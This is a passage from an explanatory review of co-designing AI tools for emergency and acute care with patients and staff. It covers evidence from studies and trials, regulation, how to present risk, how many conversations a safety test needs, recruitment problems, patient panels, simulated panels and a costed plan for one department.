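There are exceptions in both directions. Heart failure patients also wanted the tool to withhold unreliable predictions, which limits what it may assert. Ambulance crews objected to speaking with software in front of patients, which concerns how the software communicates. Patients, too, care about who decides. In *Patient- and Caregiver-Informed Considerations for the Design and Implementation*, patients and caregivers wanted generative AI to complement clinicians' decisions rather than replace them.

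The pattern may also come from the questions researchers asked. The Michigan team showed patients and staff different storyboards. Trauma physicians were designing a display for decisions that only clinicians make, so they had little reason to discuss whom it should serve. Zhao and colleagues note that the emergency staff they interviewed differed in how familiar they were with AI, which could also affect the limits they see.

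Asking everyone about the same tool is a better test. *Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI* (Long, Novak and Walsh, 2025) describes a study by Cagliero and colleagues in which 17 patients, clinicians and AI designers discussed a model that predicts death in order to identify patients who should talk about their future care. The researchers found five "values collisions", points where the groups' concerns conflicted, including one over who should receive the prediction. The design team then made it a priority to clarify that staff should use the prediction only to identify the need for a conversation. Teams could easily miss this kind of limit on how people use an output if they questioned each group about a different tool.

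### Limits that specialists and the law would set anyway

Co-design deserves little credit for a limit that specialists would have set without it. Rehman and colleagues report no patient involvement in writing their framework, yet it contains the most important restriction in the table, that a program must not settle a patient's diagnosis or treatment. They also anticipated the Michigan patients' worry that nobody would respond to an alert. They require a designated staff member to act on replies to every automated check-in after discharge, and recommend that hospitals ask vendors what happens when nobody responds in time.

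The framework covers hospital operations more thoroughly than any of the cases does. It lists questions for emergency physicians to ask: whether spending on AI will come at the expense of nurses and interpreters, how patients and clinicians can opt out without penalty, how many extra clicks the program adds per patient, and who is liable when an output causes harm. Participants in a two-hour storyboard discussion are unlikely to think of legal details such as indemnity.

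Some of the patients' requests have no close equivalent in the framework. Its stopping rules depend mainly on the patient's condition, whereas heart failure patients wanted the tool to withhold unreliable predictions. They and the Michigan patients wanted to choose how much information they saw, but in the framework the program tailors its content to the patient's literacy and stage of the visit. Heart failure patients also wanted protection from distressing news about their risk of death. Rehman and colleagues come closest when they ask for calm explanations of incidental findings, which doctors discover while looking for something else.

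Involving patients probably added most through these requests, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The framework mainly concerns collecting and explaining information, so its authors had less reason to consider survival estimates. They had also read about patients' views, and they cite the patient workshops by Seo and colleagues several times, including to support timely updates that reduce anxiety. Some of what looks like specialists' own judgement may therefore have come from patients.

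The EU's AI Act also sets limits. It lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" and software that ranks emergency calls among its high-risk uses. It permits these systems but requires developers to manage their risks, keep logs and make sure a person can oversee each system, override its output and stop it.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They are now due to apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, including triage, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

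A program that sets the order of treatment clearly counts as triage. The heart failure tool, which helps decide who can go home, might not, but it could still be high-risk as a medical device. The Act encourages developers to involve stakeholders through voluntary codes of conduct but doesn't oblige them to consult patients, so a developer could provide the required override without doing so. Patients and staff could still help decide who uses the override and what staff tell the patient afterwards.

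### Numbers or words for risk

Specialists and patients disagree about how a program should describe risk. The heart failure patients wanted words and a next step instead of a number, while Rehman and colleagues want the program to avoid vague verbal terms and give numbers with a consistent denominator, along with absolute differences. For example, a patient might read that 4 in 100 people like her have a serious problem after going home and 1 in 100 after staying, a difference of 3 in 100. If the program gave the same risks as "1 in 25" and "1 in 100", she could easily misread them because the larger number goes with the smaller risk. The framework also recommends icon arrays, such as a grid of 100 figures with four coloured in, and reports that they convey the size of a risk better than bar charts or numbers alone.

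Patients' preferences don't show which format people understand best, because someone may prefer a format that misleads them. For example, "low risk" could mean 1% to one patient and 10% to another. But patients are the best authority on what they want to know and when. The evidence on both sides also applies only indirectly to the emergency department. Rehman and colleagues cite a general guide to communicating medical numbers, while the request for words comes from 11 people in a workshop.

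The choice should depend on what the patient has to decide. If her doctor thinks that going home and staying overnight are both reasonable, she has to weigh a risk against a night in hospital, and "you can probably go home" leaves out the size of that risk. If the doctor thinks discharge is unsafe, it matters more that she understands why she should stay and what will happen next. A sensible default would show the next step first and the number, always out of 100, on a second screen. When the doctor considers either option reasonable, the first screen should show both the next step and the number. This would fit the layered explanations that the heart failure patients asked for.

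Developers could test the default by randomly assigning patients to see either words or the number first. Researchers could then ask patients how likely they think a serious problem is, what they would do if they got worse and how distressed they feel. A week later, researchers could check whether those who went home had followed the advice. Showing words first might reduce distress and improve decisions about when to come back, but leave patients with a poorer understanding of the risk. The data could not then determine which format is better, because that depends on how much each outcome matters. A group of patients would be well placed to judge that.

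### How much of the change co-design explains

Crediting co-design with an ethical boundary would require knowing what the same team would have built without co-design. The best evidence comes from Toronto, where parents rejected a display that nurses wanted. The heart failure patients clearly changed the design of their tool, but those changes have not yet reached any software.

The other cases are weaker evidence. The AI Clinician study isolated the effect of a limit, not of co-design, and the CONCERN trial did not compare its system with one designed without nurses.

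Machine learning systems also change over time, which can make it hard to see how users' input affected the result. *The ethical application of artificial intelligence in digital health* attributes this point to Donia and Shaw. Suppose patients persuade a team to stop a voice agent from saying "I completely understand", and six months later the team replaces the language model. The phrase may return, or the new model might never have used it even without the patients' request. The team could write test conversations for each limit that participants requested and rerun them after every update, so that participants could see which limits still hold.

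Health AI researchers more often identify people's values than build them into a system. Value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues introduced in the 1990s, aims to do both. Researchers using it work out which values are at stake, study what the people affected think, and examine how the technology supports or undermines those values. Long and colleagues searched for studies from 2022 to January 2024 that contained elements of this approach. They found 819 articles, reviewed 70 in full and kept nine.

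*Who Is in the Room?* cites this result as nine articles out of 819 that engaged meaningfully with value-sensitive design. The 819 were search results, some of them not about healthcare, so 819 is not the number of health AI projects. The count of nine may also be too high, because Long and colleagues accepted studies whether or not they mentioned value-sensitive design, and grouped only two of the nine as using its methods.

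In one of those two, Cenci and colleagues developed a phone app that tracks the location of people with dementia. The 41 participants, who included people with dementia, relatives and local authorities, worked through conflicts between values in a series of workshops. Six of the nine studies mainly identified values, and only two covered prototyping. Most dealt with individual or professional values such as trust and autonomy, and few considered fairness across society or the well-being of staff. The last two are among the topics that Rehman and colleagues' framework covers best, so projects could use it as a checklist of topics that participants may not raise.

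### Evidence from outside AI

Hospitals have used co-design to improve services for much longer than to develop AI. Clarke, Jones and colleagues (2017) reviewed its results in acute hospitals in *What outcomes are associated with developing and implementing co-produced interventions*. They screened 712 titles and abstracts and included 11 papers. Just over half concerned cancer services, while only one concerned an emergency department and one concerned intensive care.

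Participants generated many ideas and mostly valued taking part. The changes were usually small and practical, such as more comfortable pillows after surgery, a cupboard for warming blankets and a redesigned discharge summary. Four papers did not clearly separate ideas from changes that had been made, and none assessed whether the changes lasted. Clarke and colleagues think the published studies are almost certainly biased towards positive results.

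Only one of the 11 papers reported a randomised trial, a small feasibility study at a single centre. It tested a support package that carers and staff had designed together for people caring for someone with cancer. Carers who received it reported a significantly better understanding of symptoms and side effects than the control group, and more often got the information they needed. The trial shows that a co-designed product can help, but a package written by nurses alone might have helped as much.

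The review is also relevant to Michigan's decision to hold separate workshops. In one cancer project, patients and staff never met to share their experiences, and the project reported no specific outcomes or agreed plans. Clarke and colleagues suspect the lack of joint work was a key reason. In another project, carers and staff met only once and still produced a range of practical improvements. Two projects are too few to settle the question, but they support adding at least one joint session.

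Later reviews describe similar weaknesses. Nordin, Kjellstrom and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measurement and outcomes of co-production in health and social care* that outcomes are hard to interpret because studies measure such different things. *Co-production practice and future research priorities in United Kingdom-funded applied health research* found ten studies that developed or evaluated an intervention, and most of these only described the process or people's views of it.

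The most rigorous test of co-design in this research found no benefit for patients' recovery. *The CORE study* (Palmer, Chondros and colleagues, 2021) tested co-design with nine community mental health teams in Victoria, Australia. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which every team receives the intervention, starting at a randomly assigned time. A new group of three teams started every nine months, and the teams still waiting served as the comparison.

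The process adapted experience-based co-design. Researchers interviewed service users and carers by phone about good and bad experiences, then explored the most common problems in separate groups. After training that included discussion of power, service users, carers and staff held three two-hour meetings to design improvements. Two researchers, one with experience as a service user and one with experience as a carer, ran the training and meetings.

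The main outcome was a recovery questionnaire, scored from 24 to 120, which asked about things such as hope and willingness to ask for help. The trial collected 841 sets of answers from 287 people with severe mental illness. After adjustment, scores were 1.70 points lower with co-design than without it (95% confidence interval from 3.81 lower to 0.40 higher). The researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of about 5.4 points, so the result rules out an average improvement of that size. Scores did not improve with more time either.

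Teams updated voicemail messages and websites, set up a feedback box and redesigned a reception area. These changes were unlikely to affect recovery from illnesses that had lasted 18 years on average, and many service users seldom read websites or email. One service made a more ambitious change by adding a support worker with experience as a carer, but the role did not last. Participants still valued feeling heard and being involved in decisions.

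The trial shows that a well-run process that participants like can leave the main outcome unchanged, although it did not involve AI and took place in community mental health care, which is very different from an emergency department. The same could happen in an AI project if patients improved the wording on a screen and researchers then checked whether fewer patients died. It would be better to measure something close to what participants changed, such as how often the system breaks a limit they set.

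### How many conversations a test would need

Violations are rare, so a comparison needs a lot of conversations. ED GOAL-AI gave a false diagnosis in one of 55, or 1.8%. Suppose an agent with limits written by experts breaks them in 2% of conversations, and researchers want to know whether a co-designed version lowers this to 0.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs

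*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.005 × 0.995) / (0.02 − 0.005)² ≈ 860 conversations.

The 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. The researchers would expect about 17 violations in one group and four in the other. The total of 1,720 conversations is 31 times the number in Rahman and colleagues' study. If co-design only halved the rate, to 1%, each group would need about 2,300 conversations.

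Raters would also have to judge the conversations, and listening to all 1,720 would take 129 hours at ED GOAL-AI's average of four and a half minutes each. If they wrongly flagged 1% of the conversations that broke no rules, the apparent rates of rule-breaking would be about 3% and 1.5%, and each group would need about 1,550 conversations. The raters would have to apply the same rules to both versions. Otherwise, a co-designed agent with ten rules could look worse than one with three because it has more rules to break.

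Comparing two agents would show which was safer, but not whether co-design was the reason, because one design group might happen to include an unusually perceptive nurse. To test co-design, researchers would need many groups to design versions independently, some with patients and some without, all with the same time and budget. If there were 20 groups of each kind, and conversations with the same version were slightly alike (an intraclass correlation of 0.01), the test would need about 75 conversations with each version, or 1,500 for each kind of group.

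Researchers could do much of this testing without patients by running scripted conversations on all 40 versions, with simulated patients who press for a prognosis or express despair. Patient advisors could help write the scripts, because they know what people ask when they are frightened. Only versions that performed well would move to a smaller study with real patients, where staff could watch for problems that the scripts miss, such as a poor response to someone in tears.

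## The difficulties of running co-design in emergency and acute care

Testing whether co-design makes AI safer would take dozens of design groups, but emergency departments have trouble convening even one. The sickest patients are often unconscious, their relatives may be distraught, and nurses can't easily leave the floor. Researchers who run trials of emergency treatments have dealt with the same problems for decades, and co-design teams can copy some of their solutions.

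### Who is missing from the room

About 90% of intensive care patients lack the capacity to consent to research when they arrive, according to *Enhancing communication with bereaved relatives about emergency and critical care trials (ENHANCE)* (Doughty, Deja and colleagues, 2026). Patients who are sedated or confused cannot take part in a workshop, and those in pain or afraid may be able to answer questions for five minutes but not join a two-hour discussion. Projects therefore recruit relatives and people who have recovered, which leaves out patients who died and the most severely impaired.

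Consulting only patients who recovered well can overstate support for an AI system, as a hypothetical example shows. Of 100 critically ill patients, 60 recover well, 15 survive with a serious disability and 25 die. A team asks whether a program that predicts collapse should summon the resuscitation team automatically. Suppose 90% of those who recover well would say yes, but only 40% of the others would have. A workshop of patients who recovered well would find 90% support, compared with 70% across all 100, and recruiting more such patients would not correct the error.

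Relatives can partly speak for patients who cannot take part themselves. In two national surveys in Sweden, most people thought a relative would best convey the wishes of someone who could not consent to research, and very few preferred a lawyer or official, according to *Attitudes Towards Clinical Research in Acute Illness*. Relatives also have their own needs, so a team should ask them what the patient would have wanted and, separately, what they themselves needed.

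Bereaved relatives are hard to recruit. Doughty and colleagues identified 82 potential interviewees, 94% of them through social media, and judged 54% of the social media responses to be from impostors. They completed 18 interviews, 15 with women. Recruiting through the hospital's own contacts with families produced far fewer potential interviewees, but the team could be more confident of their identities.

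Co-design may also leave out the people who know an emergency department best. *SPAN@DEM (SingHealth Patient Advocacy Network @ Department of Emergency Medicine)* (2025) describes a patient group at Singapore General Hospital whose leaders consider very frequent visitors less suitable as members, because many have mental health problems or misuse drugs or alcohol. These visitors may find a committee difficult, but an AI triage tool could easily misjudge them, so their objections are worth hearing. A researcher could interview them individually instead.

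*Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* warns that recruiting from existing patient groups brings in too many people who understand health care and are comfortable with technology. Recruitment methods can also exclude people in less obvious ways. Women were underrepresented in early tests of MARVIN, a Montreal chatbot for people with HIV, and the team suspects that relying on clinic referrals and requiring Facebook Messenger contributed (Jaiswal, Ma and colleagues, 2025, *Perspective on patient and non-academic partner engagement for the responsible integration*).

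### Distress, pay and language

Describing a frightening emergency can bring the distress back. On the advice of their patient partners, Doughty and colleagues waited two to four weeks after a hospital's first call before contacting bereaved relatives about an interview. The officers who made those first calls left out the research survey if a relative seemed too upset. Some relatives could choose to be interviewed remotely or in person. A co-design team could also send its questions in advance and let people comment on an invented patient's visit instead of their own. Using an invented visit would lose some of the detail that makes personal experience valuable, so participants should choose which to discuss.

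Projects differ in whether they pay participants. Seo and colleagues offered patients and staff the same $100 gift card for a session. The Singapore group covers only transport, parking and lunch for its patient advocates, because it considers unpaid members more objective and credible. This argument is weak, because a cleaner who loses half a day's wages to attend is no more biased than a retired person who loses nothing. Pay can attract impostors, but a team can check identities instead of withholding pay from everyone.

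Interpreting takes time as well as money. If an interpreter repeats everything, a two-hour session contains about one hour of discussion. It may be better to hold a separate session in the participants' own language and bring a translated summary to the main group. Jaiswal and colleagues recommend bilingual materials and a short introduction beforehand.

### What emergency research can lend to co-design

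Emergency researchers often cannot ask for consent before treatment. Under deferred consent, they enrol a patient immediately and ask for permission later. In *Deferred consent in emergency neurocritical research*, Alcock, Blackwood and colleagues (2026) note that delay can harm the patient and that relatives may also be harmed by being approached in the first hours.

Patients and families seem to accept deferred or waived consent fairly well. *Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent* surveyed people involved in a trial of a machine that takes over from the heart and lungs during resuscitation. Of the 32 respondents, 81.3% supported it. However, 24 of the 32 were survivors or relatives who had already signed consent forms for follow-up research, so they were probably more favourable than most.

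Co-design rarely needs to enrol anyone during an emergency, because workshops can be held afterwards. The Michigan researchers collected contact details in the waiting room and arranged sessions for later. If a patient was sedated, the hospital could send an invitation some weeks after discharge, or ask a relative if the patient died. Recording the emergency for later discussion would need separate permission, as with videos of children's resuscitation.

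In the United States, the FDA has since 1996 allowed some trials in life-threatening emergencies to go ahead without prior consent, but researchers must also consult the community and publicise the study beforehand. *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* (Lewis, Israel and colleagues, 2026) describes how this was done for a trial of the sedatives ketamine and etomidate at six hospitals. Both drugs were already in routine use, so the trial added little risk.

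The team surveyed 789 patients and relatives in waiting rooms. It also held nine town halls with 156 people and nine "community engagement studios" with 82. In a studio, a small group with relevant experience advises researchers for two hours as paid experts. One studio was for Black and African American participants, who asked the researchers to make a deliberate effort to build trust because of past abuses in research.

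In the waiting-room survey, 92% of respondents agreed with or were indifferent to running the trial without consent, but this figure does not show how many agreed. Consultation cost about $13,800 per hospital, or roughly $81 per person reached. Publicity raised the total to $18,822 and 139 hours of staff time, not counting substantial work by the coordinating centre.

Co-design teams could copy the combination of brief surveys, which reach many people while they are in the department, and longer paid sessions with a few. They could also give patients full votes on the steering committee, as the trial did with six patients. They should start early. *The ethical value of consulting community members in non-emergency trials* argues that researchers should consult the community while the study can still be changed or the plan to proceed without consent dropped.

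Community consultation is still weaker than co-design, because researchers mostly ask people whether they accept a plan that is already written. But some trials of AI in emergencies may have to meet the FDA's consultation requirement anyway. For example, a trial of software that directs treatment during cardiac arrest might have to go ahead without prior consent. Its researchers could then use the studios to set limits on the software as well as to discuss consent.

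### Shifts, interruptions and rank

*Web-Based Co-design in Health Care* (2023) describes a Canadian project on discharge information that had planned two large workshops, the first with 35 people. One big meeting, approved by managers, was a way to free unionised staff who had very little time. The pandemic made such meetings impossible, so the team moved online.

The team replaced the workshops with smaller, more frequent video sessions. Twenty-five patients, nurses, emergency physicians and family doctors attended. The first two sessions covered how patients receive discharge information and what they need from it, and the next two refined possible solutions. Between sessions, other frontline staff could comment through online surveys when they had time. Patients who could not use video received paper materials by post and could join by phone.

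Facilitators worked from a script that covered ethics, accessibility, tone and each activity, and they rehearsed it with people who did not know the project. Two facilitators took turns leading the discussion and handling the technology.

Even so, some participants struggled with the software, and people mostly discussed what they already knew rather than new ideas. Remote sessions may therefore work better for reviewing a design than for inventing one. A team that can arrange only one in-person meeting should probably use it to generate ideas.

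Surveys and short sessions also suit a department where people are constantly interrupted. A nurse can judge a single screen in five minutes between patients, but needs longer, uninterrupted time to weigh up a system's purpose. Managers have to pay for cover for these bigger decisions, and a one-hour session with four nurses takes four hours of nursing time. A department that won't pay for this cover will mostly hear from staff willing to give up their days off.

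Rank affects what people say in co-design sessions. In the Canadian project, facilitators deliberately gave more room to participants other than emergency physicians, who were already central to the work. In the Singapore group, by contrast, the head of department and the senior nurse manager moderate most meetings. Their presence shows commitment and probably speeds up decisions, but it may also stop a junior doctor from saying that staff ignore an alert the department favours. An outsider could moderate instead, and members could vote anonymously before and after the discussion.

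### Explaining AI through what it can do

Participants cannot inspect a model, and a lecture on how it works may not help them decide what it should do. In *Sketching AI Concepts with Capabilities and Examples*, Yildirim, Zlotnikov and colleagues (2024) tried another approach with a team looking for uses of AI in intensive care. The 22 members were ten healthcare experts, six data scientists and six specialists in how people use computers.

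The first two-hour workshop began with clinicians' problems, and technical limits were set aside. Most of the ideas were hard to build, and only about half seemed useful. Many, such as a program to forecast when a nurse and a physician will disagree, required near-perfect predictions.

For the second workshop, the organisers chose seven things AI can do and paired each with a familiar product, such as an email spam filter for "classify things". Most of these products are useful even though they make mistakes. Clinicians then looked for places where the same abilities would help them. One nurse suggested using AI to distinguish sick patients from busy ones, who need many time-consuming tasks but may not be in danger. The ideas covered more kinds of work than those from the first workshop, and more of them were both useful and easy to build.

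The same team did both workshops in the same order and rated its own ideas, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Few of the new ideas could work with the team's existing data, which came from 39 intensive care units.

A third workshop therefore examined 12 ideas that did suit the data. The team filled in a worksheet for each, with sections for what the user sees, what the model infers and what data it needs. They kept asking whether a simpler version would still be useful. They chose to predict which patients were eligible for the routine tests done before coming off a ventilator, rather than which patients could safely come off it. A mistake about eligibility would do less harm. Clinicians also warned that the sedation scores in the records were unreliable, a problem the team had not seen mentioned in the medical literature.

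Six respiratory therapists and five nurses then marked up sketches of the tool in four sessions of about two hours, for $250 each. Some did not trust an algorithm to rank patients and wanted a physician to review the list. No patients took part in any of this, and Yildirim and colleagues leave open how to include them.

The same method could work with patients. A facilitator could explain that a spam filter sometimes hides wanted messages and sometimes lets junk through, then ask which mistake would be worse if the filter were sorting people in a waiting room. Participants could then look through 20 cards, each showing an invented patient and the program's decision, with two of the decisions wrong. The worksheet would also help with ethical boundaries, because it separates what a model infers from who sees it. For example, a group might accept a prediction of a patient's risk of death but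 refuse to have it displayed at the bedside.

### Groups that outlast the workshop

By the time developers replace a model, the workshop participants who set its limits have gone home. Standing groups are the obvious remedy.

Stanford Health Care has had a patient panel since fall 2024. According to Stanford HEAL-AI Lab's *Patient Partner Panel*, its ten members include people with long careers in computer science and people new to AI. They are trained and paid. For each AI tool the hospital considers, four members read a plain-English explanation and discuss possible ethical problems by video. The lab's ethics team drafts a report, and the whole panel can suggest changes. The lab reports a discussion every couple of months, but Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* (2026) reports monthly discussions and 14 recruits. Neither account explains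 the differences.

STAT News' *How Stanford patients help expose ‘fault lines’ in health AI adoption* (2026) covered the panel in May. Stanford FSI's *STAT Features Stanford’s Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care* gives examples of decisions that patients have influenced, including decisions about alert fatigue, missed diagnoses and overnight blood draws. *Engaging Patients in AI Governance* (Mello, Nag and colleagues, 2026) concludes that patients give useful advice without delaying assessments. Two of its four authors sit on the panel and the other two run the lab, so they know the work well but are not independent evaluators. The panel only advises, and hospital leaders make the decisions.

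The Mayo Clinic has a similar board of patients and community members, which has written its own framework for judging AI projects, according to *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence*.

The Singapore group is specific to emergency care, although its published list of projects does not mention AI. It began in January 2022 with six staff and five patient advocates, and a physician and an advocate co-chair it. Members serve for a year at a time, meet quarterly and train in giving useful feedback. When the department wrote a sedation protocol, the advocates preferred "sedative" and "relaxant" to "chemical restraint", and the department changed the wording.

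The group's largest project aimed to help relatives who couldn't get information. The department put up posters about waiting times, appointed someone to answer relatives' questions and sent updates by text message. *SPAN@DEM* reports that relatives' satisfaction rose from 35% to 58% and formal complaints about communication fell from 11.3 a month to 0.66. The project had no comparison department, so other changes may have contributed to these results.

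Members of standing groups can become insiders who think like staff, which is a reason to replace a third of them each year. The groups can also end up existing only for show. Senior advocates in Singapore guard against this by questioning the purpose of each proposed project. They also sign a confidentiality agreement and must notify the group's secretariat before speaking to the media about its work. These restrictions are reasonable for complaints and patient information, but a group that oversees AI should be free to report a serious boundary violation to a regulator if the hospital ignores it.

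Quarterly meetings are too rare if a model changes every month, because two of every three updates would take effect before anyone discussed them. The group could instead meet whenever an update does worse on test conversations written to check the group's limits. Under MARVIN's plan, a governance board reviews audits of the chatbot's conversations every week, and users can report inaccuracies to it.

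### Simulated patients

Because recruiting people is slow, some researchers have begun to simulate them. *Amplifying missing voices in healthcare research* (Steele, Strachan and colleagues, 2026) presents Panelyze, which uses a language model to simulate patients with different backgrounds debating a research plan. Steele and colleagues reasonably argue that available, articulate people from majority groups dominate real panels, and that dense research documents keep ordinary people from having much influence.

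NHS Golden Jubilee, a Scottish hospital, has also tried simulated panels. Professional coordinators of patient involvement rated the AI's feedback about as relevant and valuable as that of human panels, according to HTN (2025), a health technology news site. The hospital's director of research says the aim is a hybrid that expands access to patient input without replacing people.

*Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?* (Lammons, Wallis and colleagues, 2026), written by three professionals in patient involvement and a member of the public, makes the most detailed objection. It identifies four risks: distorted or invented statements, training data that represent minorities poorly, the displacement of real patients, and the loss of what researchers and patients learn from each other. More accurate models could reduce the first two risks but not the others. If homeless people are missing from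 a panel, Lammons and colleagues would see a problem of trust, access and power that generating those people's likely opinions does not solve. They acknowledge that Panelyze's developers mostly describe it as a first step before human involvement, but expect even this use to displace some people.

Picker, a British charity that works on patient surveys, compared four AI systems' accounts of patients' experiences with the results of the 2024 NHS Adult Inpatient Survey. The systems generally got the headline findings right, but they were more likely to reinterpret findings about inequalities and patients' own comments, which are the subjects where simulated patient panels are supposed to help most. The test is only indirect evidence about such panels, because summarising a survey is a different task from playing a patient.

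The coordinators' ratings show that the feedback looked like a panel's, but not that the missing people would have said the same things. A better test would give the same design to a simulated panel and to real people from the group it imitates. If the real people raised 20 objections and the simulation produced 50, including 16 of the 20, a team relying on the simulation alone would miss four objections and could not tell which of the 50 mattered to anyone.

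A sensible rule would let teams use simulated patients to add questions for the real group, but never to cast votes or justify dropping a request. Simulated patients could also help facilitators rehearse. Lammons and colleagues welcome AI that translates or adds captions so that more people can take part. In their checklist, they ask teams to get everyone's consent before using an AI tool in a meeting, and to ask a real person any question that someone could answer from experience.

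### A plan for one emergency department

Suppose a department wants a program that messages people in the waiting room every 30 minutes to ask whether they feel worse, and alerts a nurse if they do. A language model would also answer questions about the visit.

The department forms a core group of 12. Six are patients or relatives: two people who have recovered from a critical illness, a bereaved relative, a parent, a frequent visitor and someone who needs an interpreter. The other six are three nurses, two physicians and a registration clerk. A coordinator from outside the department chairs the meetings. Developers attend but don't vote. A decision needs four of the six votes on each side, so neither side can overrule the other.

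| Stage | Activities | Core group's total hours | What the group decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose (months 1–2) | 200 short waiting-room surveys; a 2-hour introduction to AI through examples; a 2-hour meeting | 48 | Whether to build the program, something simpler or nothing |
| Limits (months 3–4) | Two 2-hour sessions for patients and relatives; two 1-hour sessions each for physicians and for other staff; one 2-hour joint session | 60 | What the program may say, record and decide |
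| Building (months 5–8) | Four 1-hour prototype tests | 48 | Whether the program is ready for patients |
| Supervised trial (months 9–10) | Four 1-hour reviews of real conversations | 48 | Whether to continue |
| First year of use (months 11–22) | Four 2-hour meetings; two extra 1-hour reviews of updates | 120 | Whether an update that changes test results may go live |

This comes to 324 hours, with 28 for each patient or relative and 26 for each member of staff. At $50 an hour, the patients and relatives would cost $8,400. Lewis and colleagues put a physician's time at about $180 an hour and a research coordinator's at $80. Staff time would cost $17,680, with the nurses and the clerk at the lower rate. A coordinator working half a day a week would add about $30,400. The total is roughly $56,000 before interpreters and travel. More than half of that is for coordination, which is easy to leave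 out of a budget.

Before the first meeting, hospital leaders agree in writing to follow the group's decisions or publish their reasons for refusing. Any two members of the group can have the program paused immediately, both during the trial and afterwards. The hospital's safety lead can also pause it or impose a stricter limit without a vote, but loosening a limit requires the group's consent.

The coordinator keeps a record of every request, including those the group rejects. Four invented entries show how it might look after a year.

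| Request | Decision | How the team carried it out | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients: reach a nurse at any time | Accepted | A call button that bypasses the language model | All 200 test calls arrived, but 12 of 80 real callers waited over ten minutes; the manager assigned a nurse to answer |
| Nurses: never tell anyone it is safe to leave | Accepted | A fixed reply, and a second program that checks each message | No violations in 1,000 scripted conversations; four after a model update, which the group blocked |
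| Bereaved relative: alert staff when a patient stops replying | Changed to two missed messages, because one caused too many false alarms | A timer | Six alerts a day; staff found one patient unconscious in the first month |
| Parent: show each patient's place in the queue | Rejected, because the order changes when sicker people arrive | The program shows the next step instead | The group will reconsider after six months |

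The coordinator tells each person what happened to their request, and the hospital publishes the record without names. Lewis and colleagues acted on many suggestions from the community but could not count them, because nobody had tracked the changes from the start.

The record also has to stay open after a good test result, because a system with no violations in 1,000 scripted conversations could still have a true violation rate of up to 0.3%. At 200 conversations a day, that could mean the system tells about four patients a week that it is safe to leave, so someone has to read a sample of the real conversations.
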